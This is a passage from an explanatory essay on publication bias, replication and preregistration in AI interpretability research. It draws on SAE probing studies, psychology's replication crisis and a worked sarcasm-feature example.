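| "Great food, but the service was slow." (said sincerely) | Silent | Fires |

Only remarks like the last two can distinguish between the explanations. She should write down both predictions before running the test, because otherwise she may find a way to explain any result as sarcasm.

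The table tests what the feature responds to. The claim that the model uses the feature is separate, and its rival is that the model detects sarcasm by another route. To test this, she can ablate the feature and ask the model what the speaker meant. If the model relies on the feature, it should start taking sarcastic remarks literally. If it has another route, its answers should stay about the same.

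The choice of rival explanation matters as much as the test. A random direction is too easy to beat. It is harder for a researcher to choose a weak rival if she asks a colleague who doubts the result to name one. Even then, the researcher can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of, and neither of the group-operations teams had thought of the one that explained both teams' findings.

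The test may also rule out both explanations. If the feature fires on all three remarks, it is broader than either explanation predicts, and she needs a third that accounts for all three. If she can't find an input or intervention that distinguishes the two explanations, her evidence supports them equally, and she should publish both.

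## Publication bias and negative results

Suppose the sarcasm researcher tests her feature against a rival explanation and finds that the feature has little to do with sarcasm. She could write this up, but a negative result like this is hard to get excited about, and she has other ideas to try. If she moves on without telling anyone, the next researcher with the same hunch will repeat her work.

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem, after the place where he imagined negative studies ended up. Even if every published paper is careful and honest, the published record can mislead, because negative results are more likely to be missing from it.

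### How many positive findings are true

Ioannidis used a simple model to work out what share of a field's positive findings are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests have 80% power, so they detect 80 of the 100. With a 5% false-positive rate, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also test positive. So 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true.

In general, let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested (here 1/9), α the false-positive rate and 1 − β the power. The share of positive findings that are true, which Ioannidis calls the positive predictive value, is

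(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that this calculation is simpler in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by (1 − β)/α, which here is 0.80/0.05 = 16. The odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%.

If flexible analysis raises the effective false-positive rate to 50%, still below the 61% in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, then 450 false hypotheses pass, and only 80 of 530 positive findings (15%) are true. Ioannidis models this with a bias term u, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. A u of about 47% gives the 50% rate. It also turns some of the missed true effects into positive findings, but this raises the share of positive findings that are true only to 17%.

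| Situation | True hypotheses that pass (of 100) | False hypotheses that pass (of 900) | Share of positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% false-positive rate | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 40% power, 5% false-positive rate | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 80% power, 50% false-positive rate | 80 | 450 | 15% |
| Ten teams test each hypothesis at 80% power and 5%, and one success is enough | 100 | 361 | 22% |

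The first three rows would be the same if researchers published everything, but readers can't work them out when negative results go unpublished. A reader who saw all 1,000 results would know that chance produces about 50 positives at most, so at least 75 of the 125 are probably real. If only the 125 positives are published, the reader can't tell whether they came from 1,000 tests or from 2,500, in which case chance alone could explain them all.

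In the last row, readers are misled directly by negative results going unpublished. When ten teams independently test a false hypothesis, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If only that team publishes, readers see a discovery. If all ten publish, readers see one success in ten, whereas a true hypothesis would succeed about eight times. Ioannidis concludes that findings are less reliable in "hotter" fields, where many teams race to publish their most impressive results. In 2005 he also named artificial intelligence as an example of a field whose methods were still experimental and where researchers reported only the best results.

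Replication can correct much of this. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. In the model, a second independent positive result multiplies the odds by 16 again and raises the 64% to 97%. But the replicators have to give up the original study's flexibility. If the first study had an effective false-positive rate of 50%, a second study with the same rate raises the share only from 15% to 22%. A second study with a fixed analysis and a 5% rate raises it to 74%.

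Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called Ioannidis's argument partly circular, because his model assumes that even the best studies provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis replied that the credibility of his own examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, and that his equations work with any significance cut-off.

R is the bigger uncertainty for interpretability. If half of tested hypotheses are true, 94% of positive findings are true at 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. In the earlier example of 32,000 SAE features, of which 50 track sarcasm, only about 2% of positive findings would be true. Nobody knows where a typical interpretability project lies between these, so the 64% and 15% figures only illustrate how the errors combine.

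### Popular first, criticized later

Several interpretability methods became popular before researchers published strong evidence against them. Saliency maps were in wide use by 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of them hardly depended on the model they were supposed to explain. Researchers had been naming neurons after the examples that activated them most for years before Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that, in BERT, such examples could make a neuron seem to encode a single, simple concept when it did not.

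SAEs followed the same course. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) list eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Yet they knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. The three they knew of in which SAEs had helped each examined a single example in detail.

This pattern fits publication bias, but it also fits ordinary scientific progress, since nobody can criticize a method before it exists. Publication bias would mean that researchers had seen the problems earlier and not reported them. The reaction to a 2025 paper, which found that SAE features can look interpretable even when the underlying model has random weights, hints that some had. Lan and colleagues cite a post from that discussion in which the researcher Samuel Marks wrote that "this experiment has been done at least 3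 times". Some of those experiments may have been public, but the remark still suggests that results of this kind are easy to miss.

### One hundred and thirteen datasets

The two most prominent negative results on SAEs in 2025 both tested the prediction that a probe using only a few meaningful SAE features would do better than an ordinary probe when the training data are scarce or messy, or when the test data differ from them. The prediction was sensible because an ordinary probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few features should be less likely to do this.

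Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of the comparisons used Google's model Gemma 2 9B. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests whether a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on separate validation data would get a better test score if SAE probes were among her options. Choosing the best SAE probe by its test score would have been circular. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average test score would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also had no meaningful average advantage at any level of difficulty when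 data were scarce, classes were unequal or some labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, and the SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature never fired on the French phrase.

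Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They had used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also combined information across tokens, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too.

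Suppose 100 teams had each tried a last-token SAE probe on one dataset and published only if it won. At a 2.2% win rate, about two papers would have appeared, both favorable, and the other results would have stayed in the file drawer.

### Google DeepMind's result

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's safety training) of kinds absent from the training prompts.

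An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature did clearly worse. Probes with more features were nearly perfect on prompts like those they had trained on but weaker on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUC 0.048 lower on the new prompts than the ordinary probe, so the SAE was losing some of the relevant information. Training the SAE further on chat data narrowed the gap only to 0.039.

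SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless dataset contained questions. Fixing this also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison may understate the value of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar faults in their datasets, but could also find them with ordinary probes.

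The linear probe was so good that an SAE probe could not have beaten it by any useful margin. This made the test hard for SAEs to pass, but not impossible, because Smith and colleagues would have counted a near tie as encouraging. The two studies are also less independent than they look, since they share two researchers and rely heavily on the same model and the same family of Google DeepMind SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results with a different model and different SAEs, and Smith and colleagues cite negative results from other groups on steering and on making models forget dangerous knowledge.

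### How the researchers explained themselves

In their forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they worked harder on the baseline. They found this discouraging because they wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution. Their results had become substantially more negative since an earlier post a few months before. If they had stopped after that post, they would have left a record more favorable to SAEs without having done anything dishonest.

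Smith and colleagues had also invested heavily in SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They considered their own probing results too weak to justify a change of direction on their own, but those results, other groups' failures and the lack of convincing successes together led them to make basic SAE research a lower priority. They still expect SAEs to be useful for some purposes, such as exploring unexplained behavior.

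Readers of the forum post objected that the test was unfair. One argued that even an ideal SAE, which found every feature the model uses, might lose to ordinary probes because the model may have no single feature for what a dataset labels. Another objected to reading every task at the same layer, since ordinary probes can compensate for a poor layer by combining many weak signals. Someone conceded in reply that this could favor ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

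These are reasonable objections, and Smith and colleagues themselves became less sure that an ideal SAE should win. But before they saw the results, both teams had expected SAEs to do well on these tasks. A defender who calls a test unfair only after SAEs lose is scrutinizing a bad result more closely than they would a good one. The best answer is to name in advance a task on which SAEs should win, and then test them against a strong baseline.

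### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part kept its random starting weights during training. In probes that used five features, the partly random SAEs came within 3–8% of the fully trained ones. They were also only modestly worse at replacing the model's real activations when it predicted text. A version whose feature directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched a standard type of SAE on this measure, and sometimes beat it.

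The partly random SAEs still learned something, so the result doesn't mean that SAE features are random. But a dictionary with mostly arbitrary directions gets nearly the same score on these tests, so a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Together with the earlier finding that features change with the random seed, this is a stronger reason for doubt than an SAE losing to a linear probe.

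### The interpretability file drawer

In some ways, interpretability is better placed than other fields to publish negative results. Researchers can post findings on a forum without review, and Smith and colleagues did this because they didn't think their findings suited a paper. An earlier update from Google DeepMind also reported replications and negative results alongside promising first steps. Formal venues accept negative results too. Kantamneni and colleagues published their paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and workshops such as *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* and *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* invite negative results from machine learning generally. Many of the models and SAEs are also public, so others can check a null result without a laboratory.

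In medicine, public registers list many clinical trials when they begin, so anyone can find the ones that never reported a result. Interpretability has no equivalent, and nobody counts its abandoned projects. There seems to be no estimate of the share of its projects, or even of its papers, that end in a null result. The closest is a remark by Kantamneni and colleagues that they knew of two negative studies, but it covers only the work on practical uses of SAEs that they had come across.

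The negative results that appear probably aren't typical. The best-known ones concern popular methods and come from well-connected researchers who ran large comparisons. A student who fails to find a sarcasm feature has a much less interesting result, and an ambiguous one, because her SAE may have missed a feature the model has. Lindsey and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they couldn't tell why half of their poems showed no sign of planning.

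Publication bias can also favor negative results. Ioannidis notes that once a team has made a prominent claim, refuting it becomes attractive, and extreme claims and extreme refutations can alternate quickly. Doubts about SAEs are now common, and a paper reporting another failure may be easier to publish than one reporting a modest success.

### Replication groups and a public platform

Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety studies, ran a fellowship for this work in summer 2026. According to its post *Rerunning AI Safety Papers on Every Frontier Release* (2026), many of its most interesting results came from repeating older experiments on newer models. For example, it found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The group argues that one well-placed researcher with enough funding could rerun important experiments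 whenever a company releases a new model.

Replication would be harder for interpretability, because outsiders can't read the activations of models such as GPT-5.5. They can repeat circuit and SAE studies on open models, or ask the company to repeat them on its own. One reader of the post suggested a website that tracks safety results, which would help most if it also listed replications that found nothing new.

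Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for continuous reviewing that would run alongside peer review. Researchers could post replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticisms of a single figure, and others could comment on them or continue the work. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. In one of their examples, a researcher retested the circuit for indirect object identification with a stricter method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The result appeared in a comment on a forum post, so someone who read only the original paper would not see it.

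Lan and colleagues recognize that researchers have little incentive to check other people's work, which takes time, brings little prestige and competes with deadlines for new papers. The platform would therefore give each user a public record of reviews, replications and negative results, which they could show to employers much as programmers show their code. This would help only if employers valued the record. The platform also depends on having many users, and it has none yet.

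They also answer the objection that the field is too young and changing too fast for standards. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and argue that general techniques such as activation patching will outlast any particular version. That answer seems right for the guidelines. The objection is even weaker against a place to record failures, because recording them sets no standards.

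More seriously, users would still choose what to upload, and could leave out a failed experiment because they were embarrassed by it or tired of it. To reduce clutter, Lan and colleagues also suggest hiding posts with very low votes unless a user chooses to see everything. Null results are often dull, and a community that likes a method may vote down evidence against it, so the default view could bring back some of the bias that the platform is meant to remove. A list that researchers add projects to when they start them would be less informative than the platform but harder to distort, because nobody would know yet which projects would fail.

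## Lessons from psychology and neuroscience

Nobody knows what share of interpretability findings would replicate. Psychologists have measured this share in their own field more than once, and have spent over a decade trying to raise it.

### Repeating published studies

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. Its 270 researchers consulted the original authors, used the original materials when available, and chose samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effects. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. The replication teams judged that 39 of the 100 replications had reproduced the original finding.

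*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the newest large project, covers more fields. It retested claims from 164 papers in psychology, economics, education and three neighboring fields. The effect sizes in the table are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Open Science Collaboration | Tyner and colleagues |
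|---|---|---|
| Original papers published | 2008 | 2009–2018 |
| What they repeated | 100 studies | 274 claims from 164 papers |
| Significant replications | 36% | 49% of papers |
| Typical original effect | 0.40 (mean) | 0.25 (median) |
| Typical replication effect | 0.20 (mean) | 0.10 (median) |
| Success rate by other measures | 39–68% | 29–75% |

The newer project's higher rate is weak evidence of improvement. Its psychology papers also replicated 49% of the time, but there were only 58 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 62%. They also came from a different set of journals.

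Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, so the effects were bound to shrink somewhat. But when they extracted every result from a subsample of 200 papers, 90% were significant, so most of the selection had happened before they chose which results to repeat. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered.

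*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes two companion studies. The Center, a nonprofit that promotes research reform, coordinated much of this work. In one study, researchers tried to rerun original analyses. Only 24% of 600 papers had data available, and the researchers reproduced the published result at least approximately for 74% of the 143 papers they tested. In the other, at least five analysts reanalyzed the data behind each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought best, much as the 70 teams did with one set of brain scans. 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size.

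Neither replication project provides much evidence about neuroscience. Some of the 2008 studies that no team tried to replicate required equipment such as brain scanners. Neuroscientists learned about problems in their field mostly from reanalyses and demonstrations such as the dead salmon study.

### Did the reforms work?

Psychologists responded by sharing data and code, using larger samples and preregistering their studies, which means recording hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. Some journals also introduced registered reports, for which they review the question and methods and commit to publication before the researchers run the study.

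Psychologists have been slow to adopt open-science practices. *Estimating the prevalence of transparency and reproducibility-related research practices in psychology* reports that, of 250 articles from 2014–2017, 2% shared raw data and 3% had a preregistration. For articles published in 2022, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, put data sharing at 14%. *Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences*, a review from SIOP, a society of organizational psychologists, cites their work and puts preregistration at 7%. Small rewards can help. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a journal where the share of papers with open data rose from 3% to 39% after it began awarding them badges.

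Sharing data and code seems to make checking easier. When papers shared both, 91% reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Part of that gap may exist because researchers who share are more careful to begin with.

The clearest change in psychology since the replication crisis began is in sample sizes. The median social psychology study had 80–100 participants for most of 2004–2014 and has about 250 now. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan links larger samples to part of the decline in barely significant results, those with p between 0.01 and 0.05. Bogdan (2025), *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, found that the share of significant results in this range declined in every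 branch of psychology, based on p-values from 240,355 articles published between 2004 and 2024. If there is no effect, 80% of significant p-values fall in this range, compared with only about 26% for a test with 80% power.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a strong p-value isn't a replication. Preregistration can't explain much of such a broad trend if only 7% of articles had one as late as 2022. The replication projects can't settle the matter either, because they repeated papers from 2018 or earlier.

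The evidence on preregistration is mixed. According to Replication Index's *A decade after false positive psychology* (2025), van den Akker and colleagues found that preregistered studies had slightly larger samples and more often included a power calculation than studies without preregistration. But many of the preregistrations left room to choose variables or exclusions later, and the rate of significant results was not much lower.

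*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Even if every hypothesis were true, tests with 80% power would support them only about 80% of the time, so the 96% is hard to explain unless some negative results are filtered out before publication. The lower rate in registered reports may partly reflect researchers choosing that format for hypotheses they doubt.

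In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that had seemed to offer direct proof that the reforms work. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) had reported that new findings from laboratories using rigorous methods replicated 86% of the time. Its co-authors included the head of the Center for Open Science and Leif Nelson, one of the three researchers behind *False-Positive Psychology*. The retraction notice, quoted in Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), lists among other faults that the analyses behind the title's claim were not preregistered, although the paper had said they were, and that measures and analyses were selected "with knowledge of the data".

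Hullman, a computer scientist who had publicly criticized the paper before the journal asked her to review it, came away doubting that research of this kind helps. A commenter on her post pointed out that many published papers have the same faults and are never retracted. The retraction removes evidence that the reforms produce replicable findings, but it doesn't show that they fail to. It also suggests that knowing about researcher degrees of freedom does little to protect against them, because few people knew more about them than the paper's authors.

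### Where the comparison holds

Bell and Kampman think psychology is a useful comparison for machine learning because both fields study complex systems with surprising behavior. They add that machine learning is an applied discipline even at its most scientific, which limits the analogy. This limit matters less for interpretability, which usually aims to explain.

*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) lists the errors of social psychology and machine learning side by side for each stage of a study. It covers machine learning in general, so the last column of this table adds a counterpart from the sarcasm study.

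| Stage | Social psychology | Machine learning | Sarcasm study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Transforming data after seeing the test result | Filtering data after comparing performance | Dropping an ambiguous prompt after a score of 14 |
| Choosing a model | Simple models that miss the true causes | Models that rely on shortcuts | One direction for a concept the network may represent in another way |
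| Evaluating | Searching for significance | Searching for the best score, with weak baselines | Keeping the best of 36 sites and comparing it with a random direction |
| Reporting | Leaving out other analyses tried | Leaving out how many models they trained | Plotting one token position out of three |

Weak theory makes flexible analysis more dangerous. Hullman and colleagues note that a psychological hypothesis often predicts only that two things are related, or in which direction. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that almost everything about people correlates with almost everything else, for real but complicated reasons. He called this the crud factor. With enough participants, a hypothesis that predicts only that a correlation exists will therefore nearly always pass.

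Neural networks also have a crud factor, meaning that almost everything in them correlates with everything else to some degree. For example, a probe found sentiment even in an untrained BERT. The claim that a model's activations contain information about sarcasm is therefore almost certainly true, and we learn little by confirming it.

Psychology and machine learning also both reward novelty. The Open Science Collaboration observed that journals may dismiss a new test of a published idea as unoriginal, and Hullman and colleagues describe pressure in machine learning to claim an idea first. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing, and they suggest repeating it in machine learning. Interpretability is a small enough field that a survey could cover most of its researchers.

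Interpretability is closer to neuroscience than to psychology in the number of things a researcher can measure, but OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 has over 100 times as many latents to test as a typical brain scan has voxels.

### Where it breaks down

Interpretability researchers can copy their subject and rerun an experiment exactly, which psychologists can't do. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama. A team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and if the results differ, the two teams can argue about whether that decision was the reason. With an open model, a second team can use the same weights and prompts, so if it gets a different answer, the cause is probably one team's code or settings.

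This makes mistakes in the analysis less likely to go unnoticed, but an exact rerun repeats every flaw in the design. The sarcasm researcher's 20 prompts will give 15 correct answers every time, even if she chose them badly. The Center for Open Science distinguishes reproducibility (the same analysis on the same data) from robustness (other reasonable analyses of the same data) and replicability (the same question with new data). Across the papers in its program, measures of these qualities were only weakly related to each other. A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a finding would hold on new prompts.

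Bell and Kampman make a similar point about machine learning, where public code and data mostly help people verify a result by the original method. They propose replications that use only the published description, without the paper's code. A colleague who did this for the sarcasm study would have to write her own prompts and might find that the direction works only on remarks beginning with "Great".

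The freedom to intervene also lowers the risk of some errors. A psychologist who tests the same person with and without a treatment has to worry that the first session affects the second. A network with fixed weights carries nothing over between separate runs, so a researcher studying sarcasm can run the same prompt twice, ablating a feature the second time and changing nothing else. This makes her much less likely to mistake a correlation for a cause. However, she has to decide which tokens to edit and what value to replace the feature's activation with, which gives her more analyses to choose from. Her edit may also push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

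Data is easier to collect in interpretability than in psychology, which can make results more reliable or less. A psychologist has to recruit every participant, while the sarcasm researcher can write hundreds of prompts in a day or have a model write them, so she has no good reason to settle for a test with 42% power. But she can also run far more tests, which can produce more false positives. A psychologist who tests ten ideas a year with no real effect, at a 5% false-positive rate, will get a false positive about once every two years. At the same rate, a script that tests 10,000 features with no real effect will produce about 500 false positives overnight.

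A researcher can remove false positives by rerunning the same script on fresh prompts. If 500 features passed by chance at a 5% threshold, about 25 will pass a second test, and about one of those will pass a third. Few psychologists could run three rounds. Being able to run experiments quickly therefore lowers the risk of false findings if researchers use the time saved to retest, but raises it if they use that time to search further. Retesting also removes only the features that passed by chance. If sarcasm and hostility always occur together in the prompts, a feature that responds to sarcasm will pass every round as a hostility feature.

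Finally, interpretability research often has no population of subjects. Psychologists may study 250 people to learn about millions, so they have to worry that the 250 are unusual. A researcher who wants to explain one particular model doesn't have this problem, but she still has to sample prompts from a population that nobody can list in full, such as all the sarcastic remarks people might type.

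Hullman and colleagues argue that psychology and machine learning often don't define the population a claim covers, which makes the claim very hard to refute. If the sarcasm direction fails on a colleague's prompts, the researcher can always answer that those remarks weren't the kind of sarcasm she meant. A false finding is therefore more likely to survive unless she says beforehand which remarks count.

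### Would better statistics be enough?

Some psychologists think the reforms treat a symptom of weak theory. As Bell and Kampman describe their argument, many psychological theories can explain a result but don't make concrete predictions that could turn out false, so conflicting theories persist and knowledge doesn't accumulate. Hullman and colleagues add that openness and preregistration won't make a study replicate if its measurements are mostly noise.

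A similar argument applies to interpretability, perhaps with more force. "The model represents sarcasm" could mean that a probe can read sarcasm from the activations, that the model uses this information, or that some direction stands only for sarcasm. A preregistered study with 10,000 prompts, repeated by three teams, might establish the first meaning without establishing the other two. Tyner and colleagues similarly warn that in psychology, an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure and agree on a result that everyone misinterprets. Better statistics wouldn't have corrected the misinterpretation of the *Donkey Kong* transistors either.

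Borrowing statistics as a ritual is also risky. Hullman and colleagues call it the worst of both worlds when researchers adopt another field's methods without understanding their limits, then assume their work is rigorous. The "Turkish" features all passed a correction for multiple comparisons, which shows how little such a step can guarantee.

Defenders of preregistration reply that nobody expected it to fix science on its own. A commenter on Hullman's post adds that such practices make it harder to get impressive results from bad research, so people have less reason to do it. This seems right for interpretability. Better statistics can't supply a missing concept, but researchers can do many useful checks without one. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones without first settling what a feature is.

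Simple measurements can also reveal problems with a concept. Researchers showed that an SAE's dictionary changes with the random seed just by matching features and counting them.

Writing down a prediction can also help clarify the concept, because the sarcasm researcher must decide which of the three meanings she has in mind before she can say which result would count against her claim.

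## Preregistration

A written prediction constrains a researcher only if she records it before seeing the result, and it persuades other people only if they can check that she did. Preregistration, one of psychology's responses to its replication crisis, is meant to meet both conditions.

Psychologists usually preregister before they recruit anyone. Interpretability researchers already have the model and can read its activations within seconds, so they need to preregister before they first look at the results. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, a study of whether different models represent the same inputs alike, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) call an experiment preregistered if they recorded its predictions, settings and decision rules before running it. In *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of rules that language models learn and then lose, Li and Sreedhar (2026) set a slightly looser condition, under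 which they had to register a prediction before reading the data, even if the data already existed.

### Four ways to record a plan

The simplest way to preregister is to write predictions in a notebook before the experiment. This stops a researcher from misremembering what she expected, but it doesn't prove to anyone else when she wrote the predictions.

She can also save her plan in version control, software that keeps every past version of a file, and record the plan's hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of how groups of language models settle on true claims, includes hashes of its predictions but describes them as "local records, not a third-party registry". Someone who controls the repository can replace the plan,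 calculate a new hash and rewrite the dates. A hash is much better evidence if the researcher posts it the same day on a website she doesn't control, because readers can then check the plan against it when she publishes.

A public registry, such as the one run by the Center for Open Science, stores the whole plan with its own timestamp. Researchers can request an embargo to keep rivals from seeing their ideas, as in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies of a language model specialized in longevity. Registered reports also require reviewers to approve the plan.

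| Form | What an outsider can confirm | What the researcher could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes | Nothing | Rewrite them afterwards |
| Hashed file in her own repository | The plan matches the hash | Replace the plan, hash and dates together |
| Public registry | The plan's wording and date | Run the experiment before registering, or never report it |
| Registered report | The plan's wording and date, and that reviewers approved it | Run the experiment before submitting the plan |

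### A plan for the sarcasm study

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for experiments that treat language models as participants. Researchers using it record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding responses, and how much testing they did beforehand. The sarcasm researcher could record the same details before testing her direction on new remarks.

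| Item | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The direction separates sarcastic remarks from remarks that are hostile but sincere |
| Site | Layer 8, at the full stop, in one named checkpoint of the 12-layer model |
| Direction | Average activation on the sarcastic sentences she has already collected, minus the average on the sincere ones. She attaches the file |
| Prompts | 100 new remarks, 50 of each kind, each about a different situation. A colleague writes them without using a template |
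| Metric | Number of remarks sorted correctly, with the dividing line halfway between the two averages |
| Exclusions | Two other colleagues label every remark before anyone runs the model. The writer replaces any remark they disagree on. She drops nothing afterwards |
| Success | 65 or more correct |
| Failure | 58 or fewer correct |
| In between | 59 to 64 correct. She reports a weaker effect than she predicted |
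| Earlier attempts | She tried 36 sites on 20 prompts, and the best scored 15. None of those prompts is in the test |
| Not tested | Whether the model uses the direction |

A score of 59 would be statistically significant, but a direction that is right only 59% of the time would be of little use to her, so she requires a score of at least 65. A direction that does no better than chance would reach 65 about 0.2% of the time. A direction that is right 70% of the time would reach it about 88% of the time and would almost never score below 59.

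The preregistration's definition of failure matters most. Without it, the researcher could respond to a score of 57 by deciding that hostile remarks are too similar to sarcastic ones for a fair test. Even with it, she may come to believe this, but she would first have to report that her prediction failed.

She could also write her conclusions in advance. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers drafted the claim they would make for each possible outcome before taking measurements. The sarcasm researcher could draft two captions for her figure, "A direction that separates sarcasm from hostility" and "A direction that does not separate sarcasm from hostility". She would then be less tempted to fall back on "A sarcasm direction in a language model" after a score of 60.

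### Predictions about a maze-solving network

Preregistration can be much less formal than this. In 2023, Alex Turner and his team studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the team wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was somewhere else.

Each team member recorded predictions individually, so that nobody could later claim to have known the answer all along. Before publishing the results, the team posted its questions and invited readers to answer them too. Answers were given as probabilities, such as the chance that a linear probe halfway through the network would locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy. Probabilities make it possible to check calibration as well as individual guesses, because someone who gives 90% to ten predictions should be right about nine times. Turner also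 promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

Some of the questions were weaker tests than the one about the probe, which has a number that anyone could check. One asked how likely the team was to "conclude that the policy contains at least two sub-policies". The people who made that prediction would also decide whether it had come true, so their expectations could influence both the prediction and the judgment.

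### How many predictions held

Li and Sreedhar published a much more detailed record. Early in training, their small language model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", although "he" was more common in its training text overall. By step 925 it passed 94% of test cases of this kind. By step 3,500 it passed almost none, even though the supporting examples were still in the text. They proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough.

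The researchers registered 42 predictions, of which 22 held, 12 failed and 8 ended without a verdict. All three scored predictions about destroying the rule held. The more supporting examples they turned into counterexamples, the worse the model did. But adding supporting examples to a text where the model had lost the rule did not bring it back, even at three times the density that sustained the rule in another text. A formula for ranking which rules would survive also failed both of its tests. If the failures had been left out, readers would have seen a simpler and more impressive theory, in which changing the density of supporting examples could both destroy the rule and restore it.

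Researchers could use a "no verdict" category to hide failures. Li and Sreedhar preregistered the conditions for using it, such as an edit to the text that also damaged the model's unrelated abilities. One result they threw out for this reason would otherwise have counted as a success.

They also found two predictions too loosely worded to score. One was that unrelated abilities would stay the same "within noise", which they had to define at scoring time as within 5 percentage points. The scores hardly moved, so the choice made no difference, but it could have if the scores had fallen by 6 points.

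Shi and colleagues list every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the ones that failed. Their theory's main predictions held in the simple mathematical models of learning it describes, but several predictions failed in trained image classifiers. For example, they had predicted that classifiers trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would not reliably agree about which images are most alike. After training on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of classifiers agreed.

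Two of their other predictions remained undecided. They never ran the test for one of them because it required estimating a quantity, and every method they tried failed a preliminary check. They published the measurements they had made for the test but did not count them as a test of the theory. A list of only confirmed and failed predictions would have left this one out.

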